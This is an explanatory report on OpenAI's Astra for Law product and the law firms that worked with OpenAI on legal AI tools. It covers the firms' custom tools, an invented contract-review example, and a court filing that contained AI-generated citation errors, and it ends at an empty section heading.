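# The law firms that worked with OpenAI on Astra for Law

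## What is Astra for Law, and which law firms were involved?

Astra for Law is OpenAI's AI product for lawyers, launched on 17 September 2026. It finds the law relevant to a client's problem and drafts memos, briefs and contracts. It is built on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called that model a "generational leap", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI offered the legal version to selected law firms first. It also named five firms that had worked with it on legal AI: Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray, Cooley, Latham & Watkins, and Wachtell Lipton.

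Competitors entered the legal market before OpenAI. Since January, Anthropic had been releasing tools for lawyers who use its Claude assistant, and Google had expanded its Gemini Enterprise product for legal professionals in August, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026). Harvey and Legora, which sell AI software to law firms, compete with OpenAI for lawyers' attention, but OpenAI also counts them as customers who will build their own products on Astra for Law.

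### A configuration of GPT-6 Astra

Astra for Law is a configuration of GPT-6 Astra, not a new model trained for lawyers. Training gives a model its abilities by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. A configuration leaves those numbers alone and changes the settings, tools and context the model works with. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes the product as GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and a set of instructions for legal analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes it more loosely, as the model plus "settings, tools, and context tailored for professional legal work".

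Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw research database and the Reuters news agency, launched a model called Thomson 1.0 in August. The company built it on open-source technology and trained it on its own legal content. This training puts legal material into the model itself, while OpenAI's approach keeps the material in outside sources that the model can look up.

In tools of this type, a lawyer generally types in the facts and a question, and the model turns the question into searches, runs them against the index and gets back passages from cases or statutes. Those passages join the lawyer's question in the model's context, the text it works from when it composes an answer, and the instructions steer how it uses them. *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law* (Taylor, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed the legal reasoning side to analyse the client's facts, develop arguments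 and identify strong counterarguments. Counterarguments matter because a lawyer who hears only the case for the client's position may first encounter the other side's best point in court.

The additions appear to help. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra did better on a legal research test with them than with ordinary web search.

### What the index holds

The index covers more than 230 million URLs, or web addresses, and OpenAI adds sources daily. Riley lists five kinds of material, all from the United States:

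- case law, the past rulings of courts;
- statutes, the laws that legislatures pass;
- regulations, the detailed rules that government agencies write under those laws;
- court rules, which govern matters such as deadlines and the form of a filing;
- administrative decisions, in which an agency rules on a particular dispute or application.

The headline number counts addresses, and one state's legal code can take up thousands of them, so it doesn't show how many cases the index contains. Everything on the list is primary law, meaning the law itself. The list doesn't include treatises, practice guides or the editorial notes that publishers attach to cases, all of which lawyers rely on heavily when a field is new to them.

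The case law comes from CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Since 2023, American judges have penalised lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had made up. Searching a database of actual opinions makes that mistake less likely and easier to catch, though a model can still misread a real case.

ChatGPT can also access CourtListener through a plugin, which is easy to confuse with the index. Free Law Project released the plugin on launch day, and it lets ChatGPT query the database directly. In *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*, Dahlberg (2026) writes that it provides case law, federal court filings, citation networks showing which cases cite which, transcripts of oral arguments, and alerts for new decisions. A team could use the plugin to check every citation in an opponent's brief, for instance. Dahlberg's post does not mention the Astra for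 Law index.

The plugin was one of many. OpenAI announced 26 from legal software vendors but named only four of the companies behind them: Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters. In *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) reports asking OpenAI for the full list and getting no answer. Vendors then began writing to Ambrogi unprompted, and the first version of Ambrogi's list added twelve names, including the evidence platforms Everlaw and Relativity and the document system NetDocuments. Individual lawyers and legal engineers contributed another nine plugins, with 47 custom skills between them. All of these plugins connect ChatGPT to outside software or add ready-made tasks to it. They are companions to Astra for Law, and a firm's choice of plugins does not indicate whether it has the legal model.

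### How a firm gets access

OpenAI admits eligible law firms to Astra for Law through its Trusted Access Program, which adds protections for confidential client work. Lawyers at admitted firms select "GPT-6 Astra Law" in the model picker in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with no separate application to install. Taylor reported in late September that the product was available only in the United States, with more countries to follow.

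What made a firm eligible in September is unclear. Reuters put the word "selected" in quotation marks and reported no criteria.

Astra for Law is separate from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations, so a law firm that has ChatGPT Enterprise does not necessarily have Astra for Law. The distinction matters for the five named firms because OpenAI's engineers built custom tools for some of them on ChatGPT Enterprise.

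### Where things stood in December 2026

On 17 November, two months after the launch, OpenAI released an updated Astra for Law and opened applications to every ChatGPT Enterprise customer, as it announced in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). This appears to include the legal departments of ordinary companies as well as law firms. Customers can request access but do not receive it automatically.

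The update very probably moved the product to a newer model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on the same day. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it OpenAI's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". The web address of the Astra for Law announcement ends in "6-2", and its subtitle refers to "our latest model configuration". Neither the headline nor the subtitle names GPT-6.2, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one. It also fits the product's design, since the legal parts sit outside the model and OpenAI can replace the model while keeping the rest.

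Companies such as Harvey and Legora would use the developer version of Astra for Law through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. In September, OpenAI named this version gpt-6-astra-law but did not give a release date or price. Its release was still unconfirmed in early December.

No public price for Astra for Law has appeared, and OpenAI's launch announcement directs buyers to a legal sales team. The closest available figure is for the general model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists the API price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a developer would pay about 80 cents to feed the model a 75,000-word merger agreement. The legal version may cost more, and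 a law firm that uses it inside ChatGPT may pay on a different basis.

### The legal work behind the firms' tools

Most of what the five firms have done with OpenAI concerns corporate deals, and the vocabulary is easiest to learn by following one.

Suppose one company wants to buy another, called the target. The target puts its contracts, leases, loan agreements and lawsuit records into a data room, an online store open to the buyer's advisers. The buyer's lawyers then carry out due diligence, a review of the target's contracts, liabilities and legal position before the deal goes ahead. There may be thousands of documents, and the lawyers might be looking for a clause that can change the price, such as one that lets the target's biggest customer end its contract if the company is sold.

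Meanwhile the two sides negotiate the purchase agreement. Lawyers usually start from a deal precedent, a past agreement reused as a model (unlike a court precedent, which is a past ruling that later courts follow). Many firms also keep a negotiating playbook, a written guide to which terms the firm seeks, accepts or refuses, with fallback wording for when the other side objects. A lawyer following a buyer's playbook might ask the seller to cover losses up to 20 per cent of the price, accept 10 per cent, and call a partner if the seller offers less. Each side sends its changes back as a redline, a draft marked with its proposed additions and deletions.

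A company that sells shares to the public for the first time in the United States must file a different document, a registration statement, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the securities regulator. This document, usually Form S-1, describes the company's business, finances and risks. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so lawyers check it line by line.

Confidentiality matters in all of this work. A large firm may advise two rival companies at once, and it keeps the two teams of lawyers apart with an ethical wall, a barrier that stops lawyers on one matter from seeing confidential information from another. An AI tool that can search every document in the firm could breach the wall with a single query unless it respects the same limits. Sending client documents to an outside AI company raises a separate concern. One response is zero data retention, an arrangement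 under which OpenAI does not store what a customer sends to the model or receives from it.

### The five firms

Reuters attributes the list of firms to OpenAI and quotes none of the firms. The list may be incomplete, since Reuters writes "firms including". Riley adds detail on individual projects.

| Firm | Type of practice | Work with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | New York firm; mergers, banking, securities and litigation | An agreement analyzer that brings the firm's playbooks and selected deal precedents into the review of a new deal and proposes redlines |
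| Ropes & Gray | Boston-founded firm; private equity, asset management and health care | A system for due diligence on deals |
| Cooley | Silicon Valley firm; technology and life-sciences companies, from start-up to stock-market listing | GO Public, a tool for work on public offerings |
| Latham & Watkins | Los Angeles-founded global firm; finance, capital markets, mergers and litigation | Design of rules for information permissions, ethical walls and client instructions |
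| Wachtell Lipton | New York firm, much smaller than the others; mergers, takeover defence and corporate governance | Among the firms that OpenAI says it worked with on "testing and developing legal AI applications" |

Forward-deployed engineers, who are OpenAI engineers working inside a customer's organisation, do part of this work. They build custom workflows, which are sequences of AI steps that follow one firm's own method, documents and review rules. One example is Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer, which would be of little use without the firm's playbooks. In a statement included in Dahlberg's post, Jason Boehmig, who runs OpenAI's legal business, said the next generation of legal AI will centre on "what makes each firm distinctive". That pitch is attractive to a law firm because its competitors can also get a general legal model.

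Being on OpenAI's list also doesn't mean a firm has Astra for Law. Reuters reports that OpenAI worked with these five firms and that selected firms will get access, but it doesn't say that the five are among those selected. Still, it would be surprising if none of them were among the first admitted.

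## Did the firms help develop Astra for Law, or build their own tools with OpenAI?

The firms mostly built their own tools with OpenAI. Its engineers worked with Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray and Cooley to build software for each firm's own work, using ChatGPT Enterprise rather than Astra for Law. Latham & Watkins came closest to shaping something other firms might use. Wachtell Lipton's role is unclear.

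### What each firm did

A law firm can work with OpenAI in at least three ways. It can help shape the product that OpenAI sells to everyone, build a private tool, or get the finished product before other firms. Press coverage tends not to distinguish between them. Lewallen (2026) follows the headline *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* with a line about Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham and Ropes "working with AI company to develop legal tech". These three may not be the firms with early access, though the headline and the line together suggest that they are.

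Reuters's phrase "testing and developing legal AI applications" could cover all three roles. An application is software built on a model, so "developing" fits a private tool better than it fits Astra for Law. "Testing" could mean trying out Astra for Law or checking a firm's own prototype. OpenAI's wording is a little clearer. It calls Astra for Law a "foundation" on which firms can build, and its launch post has separate headings for the model's legal abilities and for building ChatGPT around a firm's expertise. Riley also treats the firm-specific tools as separate work.

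Astra for Law combines OpenAI's model, case law from the Free Law Project, and instructions for legal analysis. Lawyers at the five firms could well have helped write or test the instructions, but Riley doesn't credit any firm with them.

The evidence for a private tool is strongest at Sullivan & Cromwell, because the firm's own *Artificial Intelligence* page lists an announcement of a "Custom Tool Built in Collaboration with OpenAI". *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* (Sugue, 2026) describes a proprietary system and quotes the firm's chair, Julie Jones, on its purpose. Riley puts Cooley's tool in the same group.

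Latham's work on permissions and ethical walls could end up in the shared product, since every large firm needs such rules, but OpenAI might also be designing them for Latham alone. The only evidence about Wachtell is the Reuters phrase, which doesn't show whether the firm built something or tried something out.

Early use of Astra for Law remains likely for some of the five and unconfirmed for all of them.

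### Which tools came before the model

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dentons starts testing AI tools |
| October 2025 | Dentons gives ChatGPT Enterprise to all staff in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East |
| December 2025 | Dentons announces its deal with OpenAI |
| May 2026 | OpenAI launches a consulting business, the OpenAI Deployment Company |
| June 2026 | OpenAI hires Jason Boehmig to lead its legal products |
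| 22 July 2026 | Willkie announces its deal with OpenAI |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 17 September 2026 | OpenAI launches Astra for Law and names the five firms |
| Probably mid-September 2026 | Sullivan & Cromwell announces its custom tool |
| 25 September 2026 | Ropes & Gray's tool is still in development |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI lets every ChatGPT Enterprise customer apply for Astra for Law |

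OpenAI launched Astra for Law two weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer already existed by then. Two weeks is very little time to connect a firm's playbooks and precedents to a model and persuade its partners to trust the result. Work on the analyzer almost certainly began on an earlier model, unless OpenAI's engineers had an advance copy of Astra. The same reasoning applies to Cooley's tool, but with less certainty. Ropes & Gray's project had started by launch day but was unfinished a week later, and the firm gave Sugue no date for when it would be in use.

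The date of Sullivan & Cromwell's announcement is an estimate. The announcement is undated and appears on the firm's page just below a deal from 18 September, in a list that otherwise runs from newest to oldest, but it may be older than its position suggests. In any case, a tool's age doesn't establish which model it uses now, because a firm can usually switch it to a newer model without rebuilding it.

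Dentons and Willkie had public deals with OpenAI before Astra for Law, but neither is among the five named firms. Their projects are useful comparisons because the firms' own staff do most of the building.

Dentons, the world's largest law firm by headcount, tested legal and general-purpose AI tools on 25 possible uses before signing its deal with OpenAI, according to Shortall in *Dentons enters partnership with OpenAI*. The deal gives Dentons's UK, Ireland and Middle East business early access to new models and technical help with OpenAI's programming interfaces. The firm's innovation team runs workshops to find problems in a practice area, then works with lawyers to make custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT preloaded with instructions and reference material. The firm has also made a tool that monitors many sources for regulatory changes and alerts clients.

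Willkie, a firm of about 1,300 lawyers, already had five AI platforms of its own when it signed with OpenAI, including one for class-action claims and another for training lawyers. Willkie (2026) announced that OpenAI's models would help power the next versions, that everyone at the firm would get ChatGPT Enterprise, and that its engineers expected to use Codex. About eight weeks before Astra for Law launched, the legal technology site Artificial Lawyer suggested in *US Law Firm Willkie Partners With OpenAI* that the deal might help OpenAI work out what lawyers want. It also expected OpenAI's legal product to be called something like "Codex for Legal".

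Boehmig, a former corporate lawyer who co-founded the contract-management software company Ironclad, had joined OpenAI the month before. On the first day there, Boehmig wrote that no single company could do the work alone, "even a frontier lab", and asked to hear from people building legal tools. So OpenAI's head of legal products wanted advice from lawyers, and had about three months before the launch to act on it. Some of the five firms probably gave such advice, but an invitation to the whole industry is weak evidence that any particular firm did.

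### How OpenAI's engineers and a firm build a tool

The most detailed public account of the method is OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Legal-SF*. OpenAI wants engineers who have at least five years' experience in finance or a similarly regulated industry and who will spend up to half their time travelling. It calls experience with legal work helpful but not required, so the legal knowledge has to come mainly from the firm.

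Suppose a firm wants a tool that compares a new loan agreement with the terms its clients usually accept. The project would probably go through these steps:

1. **Choose the task (documented).** The engineer joins the firm's lawyers, often senior ones, and looks for a first use that will quickly show measurable value. OpenAI calls an early showpiece a "hero" workflow.
2. **Record the lawyers' method (documented in outline).** Ropes & Gray's system follows the steps that its lawyers take, as Sugue reports. How the engineers learn those steps is an inference: they probably watch lawyers work and study finished examples. A finance lawyer might read the definitions first, because a strict-looking limit on borrowing means little if the agreement defines "debt" narrowly. The tool needs an instruction to do the same.
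3. **Connect the firm's documents (documented for Sullivan & Cromwell).** The mechanics are an inference. Most likely the firm's analyzer searches its playbooks and precedents much as Astra for Law searches its index.
4. **Set the permitted sources (partly documented).** Riley describes Sullivan & Cromwell's precedents as "selected", so somebody chose them. Who chose, and on what grounds, is not public. In the loan example, the firm would want to leave out agreements with out-of-date terms and any that a client had put off limits.
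5. **Design the interface (inferred).** OpenAI asks for engineers who can write both the screens that users see and the systems behind them, which suggests that some tools have screens of their own. Others may work entirely inside the ordinary ChatGPT window.
6. **Fix the points of lawyer review (documented as a principle).** Ropes & Gray promises attorney oversight at every stage. It has not described where its system stops and waits. The loan tool might list each unusual term and ask a lawyer to confirm it before drafting any changes, so that one early misreading doesn't spread through the whole redline.
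7. **Test the tool and put it into use (documented as a goal).** OpenAI's engineers must take a project from proof of concept to everyday use, but the advertisement gives no pass mark or test procedure.

A project outside OpenAI shows what the last step can involve. On 3 December 2026, the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett announced a tool that Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data, is building for its investment-fund lawyers. The tool drafts side letters, the agreements in which individual investors negotiate their terms with a fund. A single fundraising can produce several hundred of them. Scale AI's *Simpson Thacher + Scale* (2026) explains that the test questions come from the firm's documents, that its lawyers verified the correct answers, and that the tests run again after every update. Lawyers can trace each suggested provision to its source. Sullivan & Cromwell,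 Ropes & Gray and Cooley may well have similar tests.

According to the job advertisement, OpenAI's engineers also report to its research and product teams on where the models succeed and fail, and they turn methods that work into building blocks for other customers. Work on a firm's private tool could therefore influence Astra for Law even if the firm didn't intend it to. For example, if the engineers learned at one firm that the model tends to overlook definitions in long contracts, a fix might reach every firm. This is the best reason to think that the three tool-building firms contributed to Astra for Law, but the advertisement only shows how OpenAI intends the job to work. It doesn't prove that any particular lesson reached the product before September.

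OpenAI has been expanding this kind of work well beyond law. Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Launches ‘Deployment Company’* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro for its Deployment Company, whose backers include Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. It is unknown whether any of the Deployment Company's staff worked at the five law firms.

### Building with OpenAI or buying from a vendor

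A firm that wants AI tools can work directly with a company that makes models or buy from Harvey, Legora or Thomson Reuters. Dentons has made the fullest public case for working directly. Paul Jarvis, who runs the part of Dentons that signed the deal, called this "the most effective and direct strategy". Bugra Ozer, the firm's head of data science, told Shortall that it let Dentons build what it wanted. He also said that staff already knew ChatGPT from home, and that usage rose sharply compared with earlier tools. According to Ozer, Dentons got new models the day after release, while some vendors took up to two months to pass them on.

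The vendors can get new models early. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Launches* (2025) reported that Harvey, Legora, Spellbook and Thomson Reuters had GPT-5 at its release, four months before Dentons announced its deal. Harvey and Legora also tested GPT-6 Astra early, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But a vendor can have a model for some time before its customers do. Thomson Reuters was still testing GPT-5 when the model launched, so Ozer's complaint may be fair for some products. For most legal work, the tool's quality probably matters more than a delay of a few weeks.

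A stronger argument for building is that a general product doesn't include a firm's negotiating habits or its view of which past deals are worth copying. But vendors also customise their products for firms. Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools* describes four tools that the law firm A&O Shearman made with Harvey, for antitrust filings, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review. Senior lawyers supplied the expertise. The firm and Harvey planned to sell the tools to clients and other law firms, which would bring in money but also give competitors the benefit of A&O Shearman's methods.

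Working directly with OpenAI carries a milder version of that risk, since its engineers reuse the patterns they learn. But a pattern is arguably worth much less than the material a firm puts into it.

Joel Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, makes a different case for buying. ChatGPT can now connect to a great deal of legal software, but Hron told Riley that "the value is not in connectivity alone". He thinks lawyers also need trustworthy information, the background to the client's matter, tools made for legal work, and controls suited to high stakes. Thomson Reuters sells all of these, so the argument is self-interested, but it has some force because Astra for Law's index covers primary law, while Westlaw adds decades of editorial work that explains and classifies it. In effect, OpenAI lets firms have both. Thomson Reuters is bringing client-matter information from its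 HighQ software into ChatGPT and has previewed a connector for its legal assistant, CoCounsel.

Clients also influence which tools firms choose. An innovation director at a large firm told the investment research company Sacra anonymously that clients ask for Harvey by name, much as they once insisted on particular software for searching evidence. Asplund, in *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey*, reports that this pressure and Harvey's brand mattered more than whether the product was better. A private tool has no brand that clients would recognise, but OpenAI is better known than any legal vendor, so its name could reassure them in the same way.

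A firm with a private tool must also pay to fix and update it, or keep OpenAI's engineers on, while a vendor spreads the cost of upkeep across all its customers. Willkie has engineers for this work, but a smaller firm may not, so buying from a vendor is usually the safer choice for it. OpenAI argues that better models will shrink the problem. Its *GPT‑6 Astra* claims that the model can deliver value without the custom integrations that most AI systems need. If so, firms will have less need for both vendors' software and embedded engineers.

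In practice, big firms do both. Dentons' deal is not exclusive, Willkie also works with Harvey and uses LexisNexis's AI assistant, and Ropes & Gray deliberately runs several tools side by side. In June, Cooley (2026) announced GO Lab, a service it built with Legora for startups in the Y Combinator programme. Founders can use it to check a confidentiality agreement or find the right form, according to Semafor's *New Cooley platform provides AI legal help for startups* (2026). GO Lab is separate from GO Public, which Cooley built with OpenAI. Once Harvey and Legora build on Astra for Law, a firm that buys from either may use OpenAI's legal model anyway.

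## How does Sullivan & Cromwell's agreement analyzer work?

Riley reports that the analyzer checks a new deal's draft agreement against Sullivan & Cromwell's playbooks and selected precedents, then proposes redlines. Outsiders have to infer most of the steps in between from how similar tools work.

### From draft to redline

For example, when the other side in a sale sends a 150-page purchase agreement, a lawyer loads it into the tool. The lawyer presumably also specifies whether the client is the buyer or the seller, because a clause that protects the buyer usually costs the seller money.

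The tool first compares the draft with the firm's playbook. If the firm's guidance for sellers is to limit liability to 10 per cent of the price and the draft has 25 per cent, the tool can flag the gap and offer the firm's preferred wording. But a playbook may not cover an unusual clause, and its numbers go out of date as the market moves.

Precedents help with both problems, since they show what parties to similar deals agreed and the words they used. A seller's lawyer can more confidently resist a demand for 25 per cent if the last six comparable deals settled between 8 and 12 per cent. But a signed agreement includes the client's concessions as well as its wins, and the text doesn't show which is which. A seller that was short of cash may have accepted terms the firm would never recommend, and a tool that treated those terms as the firm's standard would give the next seller bad advice.

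Wording borrowed from another agreement can also cause problems because it relies on that agreement's definitions. A well-tested limit on liability can become much weaker when a lawyer or a model pastes it into a contract that defines "losses" differently.

To produce a redline, the model writes replacement wording, and either the model or ordinary comparison software marks the additions and deletions. Lawyers mostly exchange drafts as Word files. OpenAI made ChatGPT for Word generally available on the day it launched Astra for Law, so lawyers may see the analyzer's suggestions there, but nobody has confirmed this.

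A client needs advice as well as a marked-up contract. The firm could use the same findings to draft that advice, explaining each problem, its possible cost and what to ask for. Lawyers would need to check the draft as rigorously as the redline, because a confident explanation can make a mistaken change look sensible.

### An invented example

Such a tool would be most valuable if it could find risks that appear only when a lawyer reads several provisions together. The following deal is an invented example, not one from Sullivan & Cromwell or OpenAI.

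The firm's client is selling a subsidiary that makes industrial pumps for $200 million. The client has agreed to stand behind certain statements about the business, called warranties, but wants to risk no more than $20 million of the price. The buyer's lawyers send a draft with these three provisions, many pages apart:

| Provision | Shortened wording | How it looks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Definition (page 4) | "Retained Liabilities" means the liabilities listed in Schedule 4 and any others arising from the business before closing | A list followed by a catch-all, which is common drafting |
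| Indemnity (page 58) | The seller will cover the buyer's losses from breaches of warranty and from Retained Liabilities | An ordinary promise to pay for specified problems |
| Liability cap (page 61) | The seller's total liability will not exceed $20 million, except for Retained Liabilities | 10 per cent of the price, as the playbook recommends |

Schedule 4 contains a single item, a $1 million dispute with a former landlord. Anyone who checks the schedule will probably conclude that the exception to the cap is worth about $1 million.

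The problem appears when the definition replaces the defined term in the cap. The clause then limits the seller's liability to $20 million except for any liability "arising from the business before closing", the day ownership passes. Nearly everything a buyer might claim from a seller concerns the period before closing, so the exception removes most of the cap's protection.

Six months after the sale, customers sue over faulty pumps that the subsidiary sold two years earlier, and the claims cost the buyer $90 million. Under the draft, the indemnity covers the whole loss and the cap doesn't apply, so the client owes $90 million, nearly half of what it received for the company. If the cap worked as the client expected, the client would owe at most $20 million.

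A good redline here deletes only "and any others arising from the business before closing" from the definition, leaving the cap and the indemnity unchanged. If the buyer refuses, a fallback could keep the catch-all but give those liabilities a separate cap of $40 million. The client might learn from the draft advice that the $20 million limit would not cover most claims about the company's past.

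The lawyer would still need to ask whether the client knowingly accepted this risk in return for a higher price, and whether an insurance policy covers faulty pumps. A court might also read the catch-all narrowly, since American courts sometimes limit general words after a list to things of the same kind as those listed. But relying on that argument would be risky, because the list includes one landlord dispute and is followed by the words "any others". The model can raise these points, but only somebody who knows the client and the negotiation can settle whether the client accepted the risk.

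### What a clause-by-clause check would miss

A clause-by-clause check compares each provision with the matching entry in the playbook. In the example, the cap passes because 10 per cent is the right number and an exception for retained liabilities is normal. The indemnity also passes. The playbook may have no entry for the definition, because lawyers write new definitions for each deal. The check therefore misses the client's exposure to a $90 million bill.

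This kind of review is still useful because it is quick, treats every contract the same way, and lets a lawyer verify each result by looking at two pieces of text. Sullivan & Cromwell described a similar use in a January 2026 memo on AI in deals, which explained that generative AI can find and extract specific terms from an agreement, such as change-of-control provisions, which apply when a company gets a new owner. The memo also covered legal research and using a target's public filings to profile its capital structure, board and takeover defences.

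Extraction works well when the lawyer knows which term to look for. A lawyer who asked for the liability cap in the pump deal would get the correct clause and figure but would still misunderstand the client's position.

The firm could sensibly add a rule to its playbook telling lawyers to check every definition used in an exception to the cap, which would catch this problem. But a contract with 200 provisions has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible groups of three. Most of those combinations are harmless, and defined terms and cross-references point to many of the ones that matter, but no playbook could cover them all. That is why experienced lawyers read the whole contract with particular disputes in mind. A model could do something similar by testing the draft against imagined claims and working out who pays for each.

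Late changes make the problem worse. Suppose the first draft had a safe definition and the buyer's lawyers added the catch-all in the fifth round. The redline would show a few new words on page 4. The cap on page 61 would be unmarked because nobody had edited it, even though its effect had changed completely. A lawyer who read only the marked changes could easily miss this.

Some AI systems split a long document into passages and give the model only those that seem relevant to a question. A search for "liability cap" might return page 61 but not related text on page 4, so the model couldn't connect the two. Current models can generally process an entire purchase agreement at once, which avoids this problem, though they can still miss a connection between distant clauses. It is not publicly known whether the analyzer works with whole agreements, selected passages or both.

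A tool that looks for interactions between clauses can also find far too many of them. If it flags 60 possible risks and only three are serious, a tired lawyer may skim past those three. Ranking the risks by likely cost would help, as would showing the clauses behind each warning so that the lawyer can quickly check the reasoning.

Missed risks are harder to catch than false alarms because they don't appear in the tool's output. Sullivan & Cromwell could measure how often the tool misses risks by testing it on old agreements whose problems the firm's lawyers already know, including some that later led to disputes.

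### What the firm has made public

Sullivan & Cromwell announced the tool around the time Astra for Law launched. On 1 October, the firm listed an article in which John Savva, one of its partners, talked to Bloomberg Law about the collaboration. The name "Agreement Analyzer Tool" comes from the title of that item.

Both items appear on the web page for the firm's AI practice, alongside its work for clients, including OpenAI. The placement makes commercial sense because the practice advises companies on adopting AI and setting policies for its use, and a firm that has built its own tool can speak to those clients from experience.

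It is unknown how many lawyers use the analyzer or which model it runs on. Its name could cover almost any contract, from a loan to a software licence. Riley's reference to the review of a new deal suggests agreements that are still under negotiation. Purchase agreements are the most likely starting point, because they are a large part of the firm's business and long enough that risky combinations of clauses are easy to miss. But the firm may have begun with shorter, more repetitive agreements, where mistakes would do less harm.

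### The April 2026 court filing

Five months before the announcement, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in New York for a court filing that contained AI-generated errors. No known evidence connects the filing with the analyzer. The filing was a bankruptcy motion that relied on legal citations, while the analyzer reviews contracts.

The case concerned Prince Global Holdings and fell under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law that allows American courts to assist with insolvency proceedings in other countries. On 9 April, the firm filed an emergency motion for provisional relief, meaning temporary orders while the court considers the main request (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The firm made part of the request *ex parte*, which allows a judge to act before hearing from the other side. Accurate citations are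 especially important here because there may be no opponent to correct them.

Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reported that the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted legal authorities. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reported that the misquoted authorities included the US Bankruptcy Code, the main statute in the field. A misquoted statute is easier to miss than an invented case, because a lawyer who looks it up will find a real section and must compare the wording to see the error.

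Boies Schiller Flexner, the law firm on the other side, found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on Saturday 18 April, "I apologize on behalf of our entire team" (Insurance Journal, 2026). He had telephoned Boies Schiller the day before to thank its lawyers and apologise to them. In the letter, he acknowledged that the errors included AI "hallucinations" (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026), a term he defined to cover made-up case citations, misquoted authorities and legal sources that don't exist.

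The firm already had rules that should have prevented this. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that Dietderich told the judge the firm had not followed its own "comprehensive policies and training requirements" on AI. A second review then failed to catch the errors before the motion reached the court. Neither failure depended on a subtle misunderstanding of the law. The rush of an emergency motion may have contributed, but a firm that regularly handles emergencies should have a citation check that works under time pressure.

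The firm's known response mostly dealt with repairing the case. It gave the judge a list of the errors, reviewed its other filings in the case, and found no further mistakes that it believed came from AI. It has also filed a corrected motion, according to Hoodline's *Wall Street Law Giant Eats Crow In Manhattan Court* (2026). The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest, because Hoodline is a local news site that uses AI to help produce its articles. It is unclear whether the firm later changed its training or review process.

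Mukunda wrote in an opinion column that such incidents are increasing rapidly. A database of them grew from about 90 entries a year earlier to 1,333 by late April 2026. Many came from small firms or people representing themselves, who may have nobody to check their work. Sullivan & Cromwell had a second reviewer, who did not catch the invented citations.

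## How does Ropes & Gray's deal diligence system work?

As of September 2026, Ropes & Gray and OpenAI were still building a system to read the documents in a target company's data room and report legal problems. Unlike Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer, which checks a draft still under negotiation, the system will have to handle hundreds or thousands of signed documents written by different people over many years. Its design follows the steps lawyers take, so the manual method is the best guide to how it will work.

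### How lawyers review a data room

Lawyers first agree with the client on the scope of the review. A fund buying a manufacturer might want them to read every customer contract worth more than $500,000 a year and only a sample of the rest. This saves money but leaves most of the smaller contracts unread.

A senior lawyer then divides the folders among junior colleagues, who read each contract against a checklist of questions, such as whether the customer can leave early, whether the target has promised anyone its lowest price, and whether a sale of the company requires anyone's consent. They record the answers in a shared spreadsheet and mark anything unusual as an exception. They also look for gaps, such as an amendment that a contract mentions but the seller never uploaded, and ask the seller to fill them.

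Finally, senior lawyers combine the findings, drop the trivial ones and write the report. Some reports summarise every document. Ropes & Gray wants its system to produce an issue-level report, which has an entry for each problem, so ten contracts with the same defect might share one entry.

Timing matters because the findings affect the negotiations. A buyer that learns of a problem early can ask for a lower price or make the seller fix it before closing. In an auction, a buyer that learns of it a week later may already have made its offer.

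### How the system would do the same work

The planned workflows are agentic, meaning the AI carries out a series of steps without a lawyer prompting each one. The first step is probably sorting the files, which requires converting scanned contracts into searchable text and matching each amendment to the agreement it changes.

The model can then read each contract against the firm's checklist, identify risks and flag exceptions. Sugue says this kind of review typically looks for change-of-control clauses, consent requirements and litigation risks. Building the firm's method into the workflow should also make early review more consistent. Several junior lawyers working late may read the same clause differently, which should happen less often with a system that follows one set of instructions. But a mistake in those instructions would affect every contract.

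The last step is to group the findings by issue and write the report. Each finding probably links to the passage it is based on. Public descriptions of the system don't mention such links, but the firm promises lawyer oversight at every stage, which would be very slow if lawyers had to search the data room for the basis of every finding.

### An invented example

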